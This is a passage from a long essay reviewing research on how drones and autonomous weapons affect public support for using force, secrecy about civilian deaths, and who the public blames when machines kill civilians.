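Officials can hide the results of a bad decision more easily when the victims are foreigners, who can't vote them out and whose local newspapers few voters at home read. But voters do notice when their own soldiers die. Many political scientists think this makes democracies more careful about going to war, since the people who suffer these losses can also remove the leaders who started it. Armed drones prevent much of this loss because they carry no one on board, and the American crews who fly them may sit thousands of miles from the target.

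People still make the important decisions in drone strikes. A pilot flies the drone, analysts watch the video, and an officer or official approves the attack. The strikes can therefore show what happens when the side using force is far away and risks very little, but not how the public reacts when an autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill. A state that replaced soldiers with AI would gain the same distance and safety, so drones are a good test of how much a principal's own losses restrain it.

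### Casualties and support for war

The best-known evidence on how casualties affect support for war comes from the political scientist John Mueller, who compared polls and casualty figures from the wars in Korea and Vietnam. In both wars, support fell by about 15 percentage points each time the total number of American casualties grew tenfold, so a rise from 100 to 1,000 casualties reduced support as much as a rise from 10,000 to 100,000. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), Walsh and Schulzke suggest that people who support a war weakly turn against it early, leaving those who will tolerate heavier losses. Mueller later argued that support for the Iraq war fell in the same pattern, but faster.

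But total casualties can only go up during a war, so anything else that makes a war less popular over time will look like an effect of casualties. Some episodes also don't fit the theory that casualties reduce support. Americans became more willing to fight in Lebanon after a bomb killed 241 of their servicemen there in 1983. Support for the intervention in Somalia was already falling before the 1993 battle in Mogadishu that killed 18 soldiers, though politicians often say those deaths turned the public against it. The political scientists Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argue that people will accept losses if they expect to win and think the war is right.

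Leaders may fear casualties more than voters do. Walsh and Schulzke cite several studies that found American officials believed the public would not tolerate deaths, although polling evidence for this was mixed. The belief could restrain a president even if it is wrong, much as Kentucky's judges may have acted on a mistaken idea of what voters would blame them for.

If the fear of casualties restrains leaders, they should be more willing to use force when their soldiers are not in danger. Peter W. Singer, who writes about military technology, argues that drones let politicians avoid "the political consequences of the condolence letter". In the earlier deterrence example, a weakened sanction deterred the principal only because the principal also expected losses of its own. If it can act with a drone and lose nobody, the act becomes worthwhile, even though the public is just as likely to discover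 the harm and just as angry about it.

Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun expect a more mixed result. They argue that drones will make small wars more common and large ones rarer, because a state can attack a limited target without losing soldiers whose deaths might lead it to escalate. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This supports the prediction about large wars, because he would have found that argument much harder to make if a pilot had died.

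### What the polls asked

Polls during Barack Obama's presidency suggested that most Americans supported drone strikes. Walsh, in *The American Prospect*, cites a survey in which 83% approved of using them against terrorist suspects overseas. Just Security's *Social Science Data on Public Reactions to Drone Strikes and Civilian Casualties* mentions a later poll in which 56% supported strikes on the Islamic State. In 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 58% approved of strikes on extremists, according to OpenGlobalRights' *No, Americans don’t support airstrikes that kill civilians*. The pollsters asked different questions, so these figures don't prove that support fell.

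In the same Pew poll, 80% of people were very or somewhat concerned that the strikes might endanger innocent civilians. Since 58% approved of the strikes, at least 38% must have both approved of them and worried about civilians. Their approval probably depended on how many civilians they thought the strikes were killing.

Most pollsters didn't mention civilians. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing for Good Authority, a site where scholars discuss politics, criticises the standard questions for assuming that the government's claims are true. One poll asked about "using drones to kill high-level terrorism suspects overseas", which omits the possibility that officials had picked the wrong person or that bystanders would die. The pollsters also didn't mention whether the strikes were legal.

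Kreps asked people whether they supported drone strikes, using different versions of the question. With a standard wording, 52% supported the strikes. Support fell to 29% when the question cast doubt on whether the targets were terrorists, and to 27% when it said that strikes often caused civilian casualties. Doubts about whether domestic or international law authorised the strikes had no significant effect.

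The alternative wordings weren't neutral either. According to Just Security, both added that there might be more civilian deaths "than are actually reported", which may have turned some people against the strikes by making the government sound dishonest. The experiment shows that approval is shallow enough for one sentence to halve it, so it's hard to say which figure is the public's real opinion.

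In a YouGov survey for three researchers, which OpenGlobalRights reported in 2019, participants read that American airstrikes protect American lives but also kill some civilians. Almost two thirds of the 2,000 people in the general sample then agreed that the United States should not use airstrikes "if it means killing innocent civilians". The wording may have raised that figure, because people tend to agree with survey statements and few would want to say that they accept the killing of innocents. Even so, only 26% of a separate group of 1,000 early Trump supporters agreed. Opposition among these supporters rose by 12 points when they read that military leaders opposed such strikes, compared with 4 points when the objection came from human rights organisations. If a president's own voters listen mainly to generals, then when the military stays silent about civilian deaths, those voters lose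 one of the few critics they would believe.

### Comparing drones with ground troops

Walsh and Schulzke tested whether drones make force more popular by comparing them with other ways of carrying out an attack. Polls about drones alone can't show this, since the same people might have approved of any attack on terrorists. In one experiment, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults imagined being the secretary of defense and made five choices, each between two proposed attacks. To compare how much each feature mattered, the researchers randomly varied the weapon, the target, the purpose, the chance of success, the risk to civilians and which international bodies supported or opposed the attack.

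Participants were more likely to choose an attack by drones than one by ground troops, but this difference was smaller than the effect of a high risk to civilians or a good chance of success. Republicans and Democrats both preferred drones to troops. Republicans were more willing to approve attacks in general, rating them 4.7 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.9 among Democrats.

Public support hardly differed between missiles fired from a drone and missiles fired from an aircraft with a crew of two. This casts some doubt on the view that drones have changed the politics of war, because the United States could fight from the air at little risk long before it had armed drones. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 11 weeks without losing anyone in combat. Walsh and Schulzke point out that Americans are used to fighting enemies who can rarely shoot down a plane. Drones might have a bigger political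 advantage against a country with good air defences, but current drones are least likely to survive those defences.

In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke measured support for a single attack among a representative sample of 1,000 people and another 1,202 recruited online. Each participant read a news story saying that the United States planned to attack al-Qaeda bases in Yemen with either drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. The drone version added that no American personnel would be at risk. Many people in all three groups supported the attack, and support was slightly lower for paratroopers than for drones.

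In the representative sample, after allowing for differences such as age and party, the odds of giving the attack the fullest support were 28% lower for paratroopers. Odds are the share who say yes divided by the share who don't, so this isn't a fall of 28 percentage points. If 40% of people fully supported a drone strike, for example, the result would imply

(40 ÷ 60) × 0.72 = 0.48

0.48 ÷ 1.48 ≈ 32%

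for paratroopers. Without the adjustments, the difference was smaller and only borderline significant. It was somewhat larger in the online sample. An effect of this size could matter when the country is evenly divided, but not when most people have already made up their minds. More than 70% of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003, which put a very large number of soldiers in danger.

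Participants expected more American casualties from a ground attack, but thought all three kinds of attack were about equally likely to succeed and to kill civilians. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that people prefer drones because they want to protect soldiers. That is plausible, although one group had read in the story that no soldiers would be at risk.

Walsh and Schulzke also tested for moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when somebody else bears the consequences. Sarah Kreps and the philosopher John Kaag argue that drones create this hazard because a country's citizens may support needless attacks when only foreigners will die. If so, people should be less interested in alternatives to force when the attack would be carried out by drone.

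About 1,150 people recruited online read that American forces would help Iraqi troops hold a bridge against militants. Some were told that other options, such as sending the Iraqis more weapons, would probably work, and others that they probably wouldn't. A good alternative made people roughly 10 to 20% less likely to support the attack, whether it involved drones, aircraft or ground troops. This is fairly good evidence that drones don't make people indifferent to peaceful options they know about. In real life, though, a government that wants to attack has little reason to announce that something else would work. People also have to be paying attention, and a public that loses no soldiers may not follow the news closely enough to hear about the alternatives.

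### What the choice of weapon suggests about a mission

These comparisons between drones and troops are flawed because readers can infer something about a mission from the weapon used. Governments choose weapons to suit the mission. In 2011 Obama sent Navy commandos instead of a drone to Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, partly because he wanted to be sure who was there. A person who reads about a ground raid may therefore assume that the target is unusually important, while someone who reads about a drone strike may assume that the area is too dangerous for soldiers. If the two groups have different missions in mind, the experiment can't show whether they are reacting to the weapon or to the mission.

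The same problem would arise if a researcher asked people how worried they were about a patient having surgery and another taking pills. They would worry more about the surgery patient, partly because surgery is risky but also because they would assume that patient was sicker. To find out what people think of the treatments themselves, the researcher would have to tell them that both patients had the same illness.

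In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) repeated and extended the earlier design in three survey experiments, but led participants to believe that weather conditions had determined whether the attack used drones or ground troops. Participants therefore could not infer from the weapon how important or dangerous the mission was. Support for military action no longer differed between drones and troops. This correction is more convincing because Walsh co-wrote the original research.

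The result considerably weakens the claim that drones make the public more willing to support force. The original effect was modest and seems to have come at least partly from what people assumed about the mission. Still, failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and the weather story may have led readers to make a new assumption. If commanders would have sent soldiers on a clear day, readers may have concluded that the soldiers would be fairly safe, which would have reduced the fear of casualties that the study was meant to measure.

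Voters also draw these conclusions in real life, so a president who announces a drone strike may benefit from the impression that the mission is limited and that sending troops would have been reckless. The original experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to how people respond to an announcement, but the replication better shows whether they care about the weapon itself. Neither covers attacks that a government would never have proposed without drones, which are mostly what people worry about.

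Research in Europe also casts doubt on casualties as the explanation. In *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025) surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, which face different threats and differ in their willingness to use force. Participants imagined their own government retaliating for a terrorist attack. In all three countries, they preferred drone strikes to traditional military operations, and their support for the strikes fell when the researchers raised ethical objections. Telling them that drones reduce the danger to soldiers did not significantly change their support.

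They may already have known this, since it is the most obvious fact about drones. They may also have preferred drones for other reasons, such as an impression that drone strikes are small, precise, and quick. Alparone and colleagues based their questions on the earlier American studies, so assumptions about the mission could explain some of the preference in Europe too.

### Precise weapons and civilian deaths

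Drones may also make the use of force more politically damaging, because people expect more from a precise weapon. Their crews can watch a target for hours, choose the moment and call off the attack if a child walks into view. When civilians die anyway, people can easily imagine how somebody could have prevented it, which makes that person easier to blame.

In 2013 Walsh tested this in an experiment that he and Schulzke also describe in their book. Participants were given a story about a planned American attack on insurgents in Pakistan. Versions of the story differed in the weapon used and in the civilian share of deaths from similar attacks in the past. All participants said how satisfied they were with the plan, then learned that the attack had killed the insurgents and some civilians, and said again how satisfied they were. They also said how much the United States should pay each victim's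 family. The table shows their average answers on compensation, converted to approximate dollars.

| What participants read | Civilians' share of past deaths | Change in satisfaction (5-point scale) | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with precise missiles | 3% | –0.63 | $30,000 |
| Crewed aircraft with precise missiles | 3% | –0.59 | $27,000 |
| Crewed aircraft with bombs | 35% | +0.09 | $28,000 |
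| Crewed aircraft with bombs | 50% | +0.09 | $27,000 |

People were disappointed when a precise weapon killed civilians, but not when a crude one did. Just Security takes this to mean that drones may create more opposition than crewed aircraft. The table offers only limited support for that. Satisfaction fell almost as much when the precise missiles came from a crewed plane, so people seem to have been reacting mainly to the promise of precision. The drone made a clear difference only to compensation.

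Before they knew the outcome, participants were much more supportive of the precise attacks. They rated them about 2.3 on a scale from 1 (strongly approve) to 4 (strongly disapprove), compared with 3.0 or more for the bombs. As with the outrage at AeonTech, the starting points were different, so a bigger drop in satisfaction doesn't mean that the strike ended up less popular. A government that promises precision may win more support for an attack at first than it loses when the attack goes wrong.

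The promise does give critics a standard to use. In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke varied whether a drone strike in Yemen was likely to hit only fighters, whether the fighters threatened the United States and whether the strike was legal. Support fell when the military couldn't be sure that everyone it killed would be a fighter, and this mattered more than whether the fighters threatened Americans. Support also fell when participants read that the strike would violate international law, but it didn't fall consistently when they read that the strike might do so. This difference may explain why the legal doubts in Kreps's experiment had so little effect. Governments can nearly always find a lawyer who will defend a strike, so voters will usually hear that experts disagree about whether it is legal.

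In an earlier online experiment with 1,248 people, Walsh compared how civilian deaths and American casualties affect support for force. Compared with support for a drone strike that would succeed without killing any Americans or civilians, support was lower when the strike would probably fail, lower still when a raid with about 25 American casualties replaced the drone, and lowest when the drone strike would kill civilians. Participants thus seemed to care about foreign civilians at least as much as about their own soldiers. This probably doesn't hold in practice, given how much more attention American newspapers give to American deaths. But the result suggests that the public could restrain drone strikes if it knew about the civilians they killed.

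Governments can also make people more tolerant of these deaths by changing why they use drones and who limits their use. In *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, Lushenko reports a survey experiment from March 2021 that varied both. Strikes either supported troops in a recognised war zone or were part of a wider strategy of killing terrorist leaders elsewhere. The country either set its own rules for protecting civilians or accepted rules from other countries as well. Whether people saw a strike as legitimate depended on both factors together, rather than on any single principle such as protecting soldiers. Strikes seemed more legitimate when other countries appeared to have some control. If such a strike also supported troops in battle, participants could clear the country of moral blame for killing civilians.

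Some of this leniency makes sense, because outside control may prevent deaths. But Lushenko notes that the appearance of control is enough to produce it. A government could therefore reduce the blame it receives for civilian deaths by joining an oversight body that rarely refuses anything, just as a welfare agency could regain trust by appointing a reviewer with little power to correct its algorithm.

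### Secrecy about civilian deaths

In all these experiments, researchers told participants how many civilians had died or were likely to die. Voters depend on the government, journalists or monitoring groups for that information. In a May 2013 speech, Obama admitted that the precision and secrecy of drone strikes could end up "shielding our government from the public scrutiny that a troop deployment invites". A counterargument in Just Security is that secrecy can also make people fear the worst. But if mentioning civilians can cut support from 52% to 27%, as it did in Kreps's experiment, officials have a strong reason to keep the subject out of the news.

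Even US officials sometimes don't know whom they have killed. The United States first aimed its strikes at people it had identified, but from 2008 it also attacked groups of men in Pakistan because they behaved like militants, for example by travelling in an armed convoy. Many people in the region who weren't militants also carried weapons and travelled in groups for safety. It is difficult to prove that a dead man was a civilian when nobody knows his name, and few foreign reporters could get to these areas to ask.

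Official counts of civilian deaths have been far below independent ones. In July 2016 the Obama administration published its first total for strikes outside recognised war zones, covering 2009 to 2015. It reported between 64 and 116 civilian deaths in 473 strikes, while the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which collected local reports, estimated between 380 and 801. Counts for bombing in general show a similar gap. The monitoring group Airwars estimated that the American-led campaign in Iraq and Syria killed between 7,745 and 12,561 civilians from August 2014 to April 2019, according to OpenGlobalRights. The Pentagon acknowledged only 120 civilian deaths for 2018, and the shorter period is far from enough to explain the difference.

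Obama had also ordered the director of national intelligence to publish such a count every year. President Trump ended this requirement in March 2019, and his administration called it superfluous because Congress already required the Pentagon to report civilian deaths. But the Pentagon's reports covered only military operations, while the annual count had also included strikes by the CIA, which doesn't normally acknowledge them. Voters therefore lost the only regular official figure that covered the most secret part of the programme. The figure was imperfect, but journalists and monitoring groups could check it.

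A 2021 strike in Kabul shows that the public learns the truth about a drone strike quickly only in unusual circumstances. On 29 August, three days after a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, the American military was looking for a second attacker. Drone crews followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and saw men loading containers they thought held explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the containers held water. A missile hit the car in the courtyard of his home and killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

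The military at first said it had stopped an imminent attack, and its most senior officer, General Mark Milley, called the strike "righteous". On 10 September the *New York Times* published an investigation that used security camera footage to reconstruct Ahmadi's day. A week later the Pentagon admitted it had killed ten civilians and no terrorists. Reporters could reach the house within hours, the aid group had cameras at its office, and the American withdrawal from Kabul had drawn worldwide attention, none of which would have been true for a family in a remote valley.

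The public knew about the harm and which organisation had caused it, but the Pentagon punished nobody. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no crime or negligence. He found that the crew and their commanders had interpreted what they saw to fit what they expected, and had communicated poorly. A child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, although Said thought this was easy to miss in the moment. In December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted two senior commanders' recommendation not to discipline anyone.

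Said's conclusion may be fair to the individuals, who were working under great pressure and feared another bombing. It also illustrates the problem of many hands, since each person's mistake seemed too small to punish. Unlike in Tempe, no moral crumple zone formed, perhaps because the institution that would have punished the crew was also responsible for the strike. The military investigated itself and chose the consequences, so the relatives had no independent forum that could impose any.

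After the scandal over the Kabul strike, the Pentagon promised to compensate the family. In 2022, following that strike and a series of newspaper investigations into other airstrikes, it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. Publicity prompted this response, rather than any punishment. No one can say whether the strike lost President Biden any votes, because it happened during a chaotic withdrawal that had already damaged his popularity.

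### Whether leaders used force more often

Even if drones had a large effect on public opinion, that wouldn't prove that they led leaders to use force more often. The number of strikes did rise, from 57 in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under George W. Bush to 563 under Obama, most of them by drones, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Obama had won office partly by promising to bring troops home from Iraq. Walsh and Schulzke note that Congress rarely criticized the strikes, even when the opposing party controlled it, and think the strikes continued partly because they were popular with both parties.

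But in the same years, the military and the CIA also acquired many more drones, and intelligence on militants in Pakistan improved. Some of the strikes may have replaced raids, heavier bombing or a longer occupation, in which case drones could have reduced the overall violence while making individual attacks more frequent. Settling this would require knowing what Bush and Obama would have done without drones. Neither seems likely to have sent soldiers into Pakistan hundreds of times, if only because Pakistan would have resisted. Drones therefore probably made many of these attacks possible, but diplomatic and practical obstacles may have mattered as much as the American public's fear of casualties.

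The most direct evidence about a leader's thinking is Obama's speech, in which he said that drones could tempt a president and his advisers to see them as "a cure-all for terrorism". He did not say that any particular strike had been unnecessary, but he had approved hundreds by then and knew firsthand how the decisions felt. According to Lushenko, public anger also encouraged Obama to require near certainty that a strike would kill no civilians. This is some evidence that political feedback could change the rules for drone strikes even though no American soldiers were dying in them.

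Leaders can also fight without the public's support. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war* reported that approval of the American war with Iran had been below 40% since the United States and Israel launched their first strikes on 28 February 2026, unlike in the opening months of other recent wars. In October, the Pew Research Center's *Iran Conflict Remains Deeply Unpopular* (Hartig, 2026) reported that 65% of Americans disapproved of how President Trump was handling the war, and that many expected it to last for months more. These polls concern the whole war, including the strike on a school in Minab, and not drones in particular. But a president who will fight for months against the wishes of most voters is unlikely to be stopped by a difference of a few points in support between a drone strike and a ground attack.

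## Autonomous weapons and blame for civilian deaths

A drone pilot decides when to fire, so if the missile kills a child, people can ask the pilot what they saw and why they fired. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. The Israeli Harpy, for example, searches for enemy radar and dives onto it, and the people who launched it cannot stop it once it has found a target. If a more advanced weapon of this kind killed civilians, there would be no pilot to question, and Sparrow thinks that nobody could fairly be held responsible. But political feedback depends on whom the public blames, whether or not the blame is fair.

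### Blame on the operator

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. The experiments varied a military system's autonomy, from full human control to full machine autonomy, and measured support for using force, trust in the system, and blame for the drone's operator after a mistake killed civilians. Participants blamed the operator less as the system's autonomy increased.

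Zwald and colleagues also separated trust in the system's reliability from interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another. Greater autonomy reduced interpersonal trust but had little effect on trust in reliability, so expectations about how often the machine would err probably don't explain why participants excused the operator. A simpler explanation is that an operator who doesn't choose the target has less power to prevent the mistake, which in the path model is a good reason for less blame.

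This is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because the operator loses blame along with control. That would benefit operators, but they rarely decide whether a country uses such weapons. Measuring only the operator's blame can't establish whether the rest moved to a commander, moved to the machine or disappeared.

In the study of the judge and the drunk driver, which Kennedy and Ozer also worked on, advice from an algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. The judge could reject the advice, whereas the operator of a fully autonomous drone makes no decision about the target. People may excuse someone for handing over a decision completely but not for taking bad advice. If so, a military could protect its operators from blame better by removing them from the decision than by giving them AI advisers.

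By contrast, *Public Perception, Approval of and Blame Attribution in Using Military Drones*, a University of Houston thesis, found that people tended to blame the humans involved for unintended deaths, whatever the drone's level of autonomy. It also found that the public struggles to understand what drones at different levels of autonomy can do. Some participants may have assumed that a person was still in control, as people reading about a real strike might. The experiments by Zwald and colleagues are stronger evidence that blame can fall when people know the machine was acting alone.

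### Blame on the machine

Philosophers often assume that people would find it absurd to blame a weapon. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017), in *AI in the Sky*, tested this with a dilemma about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the missile would risk a child's life, and cancelling the strike would risk a terrorist attack. Participants in the three studies read that a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent made the choice.

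While 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, only 51% were comfortable judging the autonomous drone. Those who were comfortable applied the same standard to the pilot, the drone and the AI, and in each case more than 80% favored launching. Because this comparison left out almost half of the people asked about the drone, it shows how people judge a machine once they accept that it can be judged, but not how the whole public would react.

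Participants who applied the same standard to humans and machines still blamed them differently. The differences depended on whether the missile was launched, and Malle and colleagues trace them to how people think about the chain of command. A pilot belongs to an organisation and has superiors whose orders can justify the pilot's actions. Participants were less likely to see a machine as part of that organisation, so they explained and justified its choices differently.

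That could weaken political feedback. Seeing a pilot as part of a chain of command naturally leads people to question whoever gave the orders, but if they see a drone as acting by itself, they may not think to ask who approved its use or decided how cautious it should be. The missile dilemma study didn't test this, but an official who calls a strike the machine's decision would encourage people not to ask.

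In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) measured how much people blamed a military robot and the humans responsible for it. Their 282 participants read about an armed humanoid robot on a raid to capture or kill a terrorist. A commanding officer ordered a technical operator to send the robot in, and it fired its machine gun in circumstances that were "not fully clear". The raid team found two dead men and an injured girl, who later died.

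Half of the participants read about a robot with advanced sensors, better recognition of people and objects, and less human supervision. The others read about a simpler robot. These are the average ratings of blame for what happened to the girl, on a seven-point scale:

| Who received the blame | Simpler robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
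| Operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

Participants blamed the more sophisticated robot more, but they did not blame the officer any less. They blamed the operator slightly less, in the same direction as in the experiments by Zwald and colleagues, but the difference was not statistically significant. The extra blame on the robot was therefore mostly in addition to the blame on people, and participants still blamed both the officer and the operator much more than the robot.

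However, participants who blamed the robot more tended to blame the officer slightly less, with a weak correlation of –0.16. The sample was also too small to detect a minor shift in blame reliably. Because every participant read about a robot, the experiment can't show whether the officer would have received more or less blame for sending a soldier.

In two other experiments, Dawtry and Callan had participants read about accidents in factories, hospitals and other places, changing only whether the cause was called a "machine" or an "autonomous robot". Participants blamed the "autonomous robot" more, by about 0.3 points out of seven. In the one experiment that also measured blame for the manager in charge of safety, the name made no difference to the manager's blame. Calling a weapon autonomous may therefore make people somewhat more willing to blame it, but the label alone doesn't seem to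 reduce blame for the people in charge.

People assign blame differently when a human and a machine each act independently. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with a total of 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, and breaking one increased blame by about the same amount for humans and machines. In the third study, the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whichever was human.

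This differs from the crash experiments by Awad and colleagues, in which people blamed the human more when both drivers made mistakes. In those crashes, one driver was supposed to correct the other, whereas Meier and colleagues described a human and a machine acting independently. Perhaps people blame a human most when they expect that person to supervise the machine. If so, an army could reduce the blame on its soldiers by describing a weapon as an independent member of the unit rather than something they supervise.

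These experiments differ on whether machines reduce the blame people receive, but the differences make some sense. The operator was blamed less when a machine took over the choice of target. The officer and the safety manager were blamed no less when the machine became more sophisticated or was renamed, because their own part in the harm hadn't changed. When a human and a machine have contributed separately to the harm, blaming one can make the other seem less guilty.

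### Blame on the commander

The commander matters more than the operator for deterrence because the commander can decide whether to use the weapon. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, presented a version of Sparrow's example to 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

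Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human pilot, but they held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a human. The table shows these differences in standard deviations.

| Country | Fall in the pilot's responsibility | Rise in the general's responsibility |
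|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 1.22 | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.89 | 0.65 |

The average responsibility assigned to the pilot and the general together did not change significantly in any of the countries. The study was large enough to almost certainly detect a drop of half a standard deviation, but it could have missed a small one.

American and German participants clearly held the general responsible only when he had sent the AI. When he had sent Woods, the human pilot, his average rating did not differ significantly from the middle of the scale. Japanese participants held him responsible in both cases. A human pilot seems to protect a general from blame better than an AI does, probably because people expect a trained officer to know that killing prisoners is a crime.

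When an AI replaces a human pilot, part of the responsibility for civilian deaths falls on something nobody can punish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate the pilot's responsibility at 6 out of 7 and the general's at 4. If an AI replaces the pilot, they rate the AI and the general at 5 each. The average is 5 in both cases, so no responsibility seems to have been lost. But the most responsible person a court could try was a pilot rated 6, and is now a general rated 5.

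In the real results, too, participants held the general who sent the AI significantly less responsible than they held the human pilot. Kneer and Christen probably mean this when they conclude that people partly excuse those higher up the chain of command who work with autonomous systems. Taken literally, that conclusion contradicts their finding that participants held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending Woods.

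It is less certain whether people would go on to punish the commander. Kneer and Christen cite research by Feier and colleagues, who found that superiors escaped more punishment by delegating to machines than to people. But in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, delegating to another player protected the principal from punishment much better than delegating to a die. Survey respondents could hold a general more responsible and the general could still escape punishment, especially if the military investigates itself, as the American military did after the Kabul strike.

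People may also punish the wrong person. The philosopher John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases in which people want to punish somebody but nobody deserves it. They might then blame a careful programmer or officer. Kneer and Christen point out the opposite danger, that people may blame the machine when a human was at fault. Danaher warns that manufacturers and users could encourage this on purpose. In both countries where participants rated the general's responsibility above the middle of the scale, they also rated the AI's above it, so people might be receptive to such a strategy.

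Participants knew which officer was in charge, but the military may not reveal this after a real strike. None of these experiments measured how people judged a president or minister, which is a serious gap in the evidence for a democracy, because voters can remove a president but not a general. The most senior person was a general in the story of the surrendering soldiers and the commanding officer in the story of the raid. If people blame a general more for using an AI, they might also blame the president who bought it, or they might blame the president less because they already have somebody to blame. The experiment by Bertelli and Van Ryzin supports the second possibility, since naming an administrator moved blame away from the politician.

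A president could still face consequences indirectly. If generals expect more blame for using an autonomous weapon than for sending pilots, they may be reluctant to use it or may insist on written orders. Written orders would make it easier to trace a later harm to the politician who gave them. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the generals' caution would not constrain a leader who appoints only willing generals.

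### Whether responsibility worries the public

Many opponents of autonomous weapons worry that nobody would answer for the deaths, which gives them a reason to demand clear rules about responsibility before their government uses the weapons. In a 2020 survey by the polling company Ipsos, about 61% of people across the countries surveyed opposed such weapons. Roughly 53% of those opponents agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable, but more of them, about 66%, agreed that letting machines decide whom to kill would cross a moral line.

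People can agree with a reason in a survey even if it didn't change their minds. To find out what does change minds, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran an experiment with 999 Americans in June 2022, reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023). Participants read about a United Nations operation against the militant group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The commander wanted to attack a suspected training camp in a village and had to choose between a drone controlled by a human pilot and one whose computer program would choose the target. Participants said which drone they preferred.

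Only 7% preferred the autonomous drone when they read nothing about its accuracy. Their odds of choosing it doubled when they read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. The odds then rose about tenfold in another group, which read that the piloted drone was modestly more likely to make that mistake. Starting from 7%, these increases imply

Equal risk: (7 ÷ 93) × 2.01 ≈ 0.15, or about 13% of people

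Piloted drone riskier: 0.15 × 10.24 ≈ 1.55, or about 61% of people

A modest advantage in accuracy was therefore enough to raise support for the autonomous weapon from a tiny minority to a majority. A much larger advantage had little further effect, so a substantial group still preferred the human pilot even when the pilot was likely to kill more civilians by mistake.

One group read that the risks were equal and that military officers would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. This group was no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than participants who read only that the risks were equal. They may not have believed the promise of accountability, or they may have already assumed that somebody would be held accountable.

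A separate survey of 1,037 Americans makes the second explanation less likely. Fifty-seven percent thought it would be harder to establish legal accountability for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone than by a piloted one, and 55% thought the same about moral responsibility. But respondents who expected this difficulty were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone. When participants in the main experiment explained their choice in their own words, they rarely mentioned responsibility and wrote much more often about machines making mistakes.

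Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka also tested whether people object to autonomous killing because they see it as an insult to human dignity. A month after the experiment, they asked 836 of the participants how far they agreed that terrorists deserve dignity and that only humans should kill humans. They also asked about an imaginary machine for executing prisoners. Those who cared more about dignity were more likely to prefer the piloted drone, but many set this concern aside when the autonomous drone was more accurate. In the separate survey, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a piloted drone and being killed by an autonomous one, but 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. One participant in the main experiment wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

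Respondents had to choose between two drones, with no option to call off the attack, so the 61% may include people who opposed the whole operation and can't be read as support for a strike. The researchers also supplied the accuracy figures. In a real war, these would probably come from the military, whose counts of civilian deaths from drone strikes have been far below independent ones. If a claim of greater accuracy can win over the public that easily, a government has a strong reason to make it and little reason to explain who will be held accountable if it is false.

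Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons argue that public opposition is a reason for one, citing the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that refers to "the dictates of public conscience". But opposition that depends on how accurate people think the weapons are could weaken as the technology improves. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka suggest that campaigners combine warnings about errors with the moral objection, which does not depend on the state of the technology.

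### Evidence from other countries

Most of these experiments were on Americans, and many described the targets as terrorists, whom people may be more willing to kill. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The type of enemy had no significant effect. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries. Chinese participants were more supportive overall, though caution about criticising the state may explain some of that.

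In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Three were not lethal, such as analysing satellite images to find supply routes. The others were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

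The fully autonomous system had the least support in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The question described a defensive system attacking enemy units and didn't mention civilians, so people would probably be less favourable to a weapon that searches for targets in a city.

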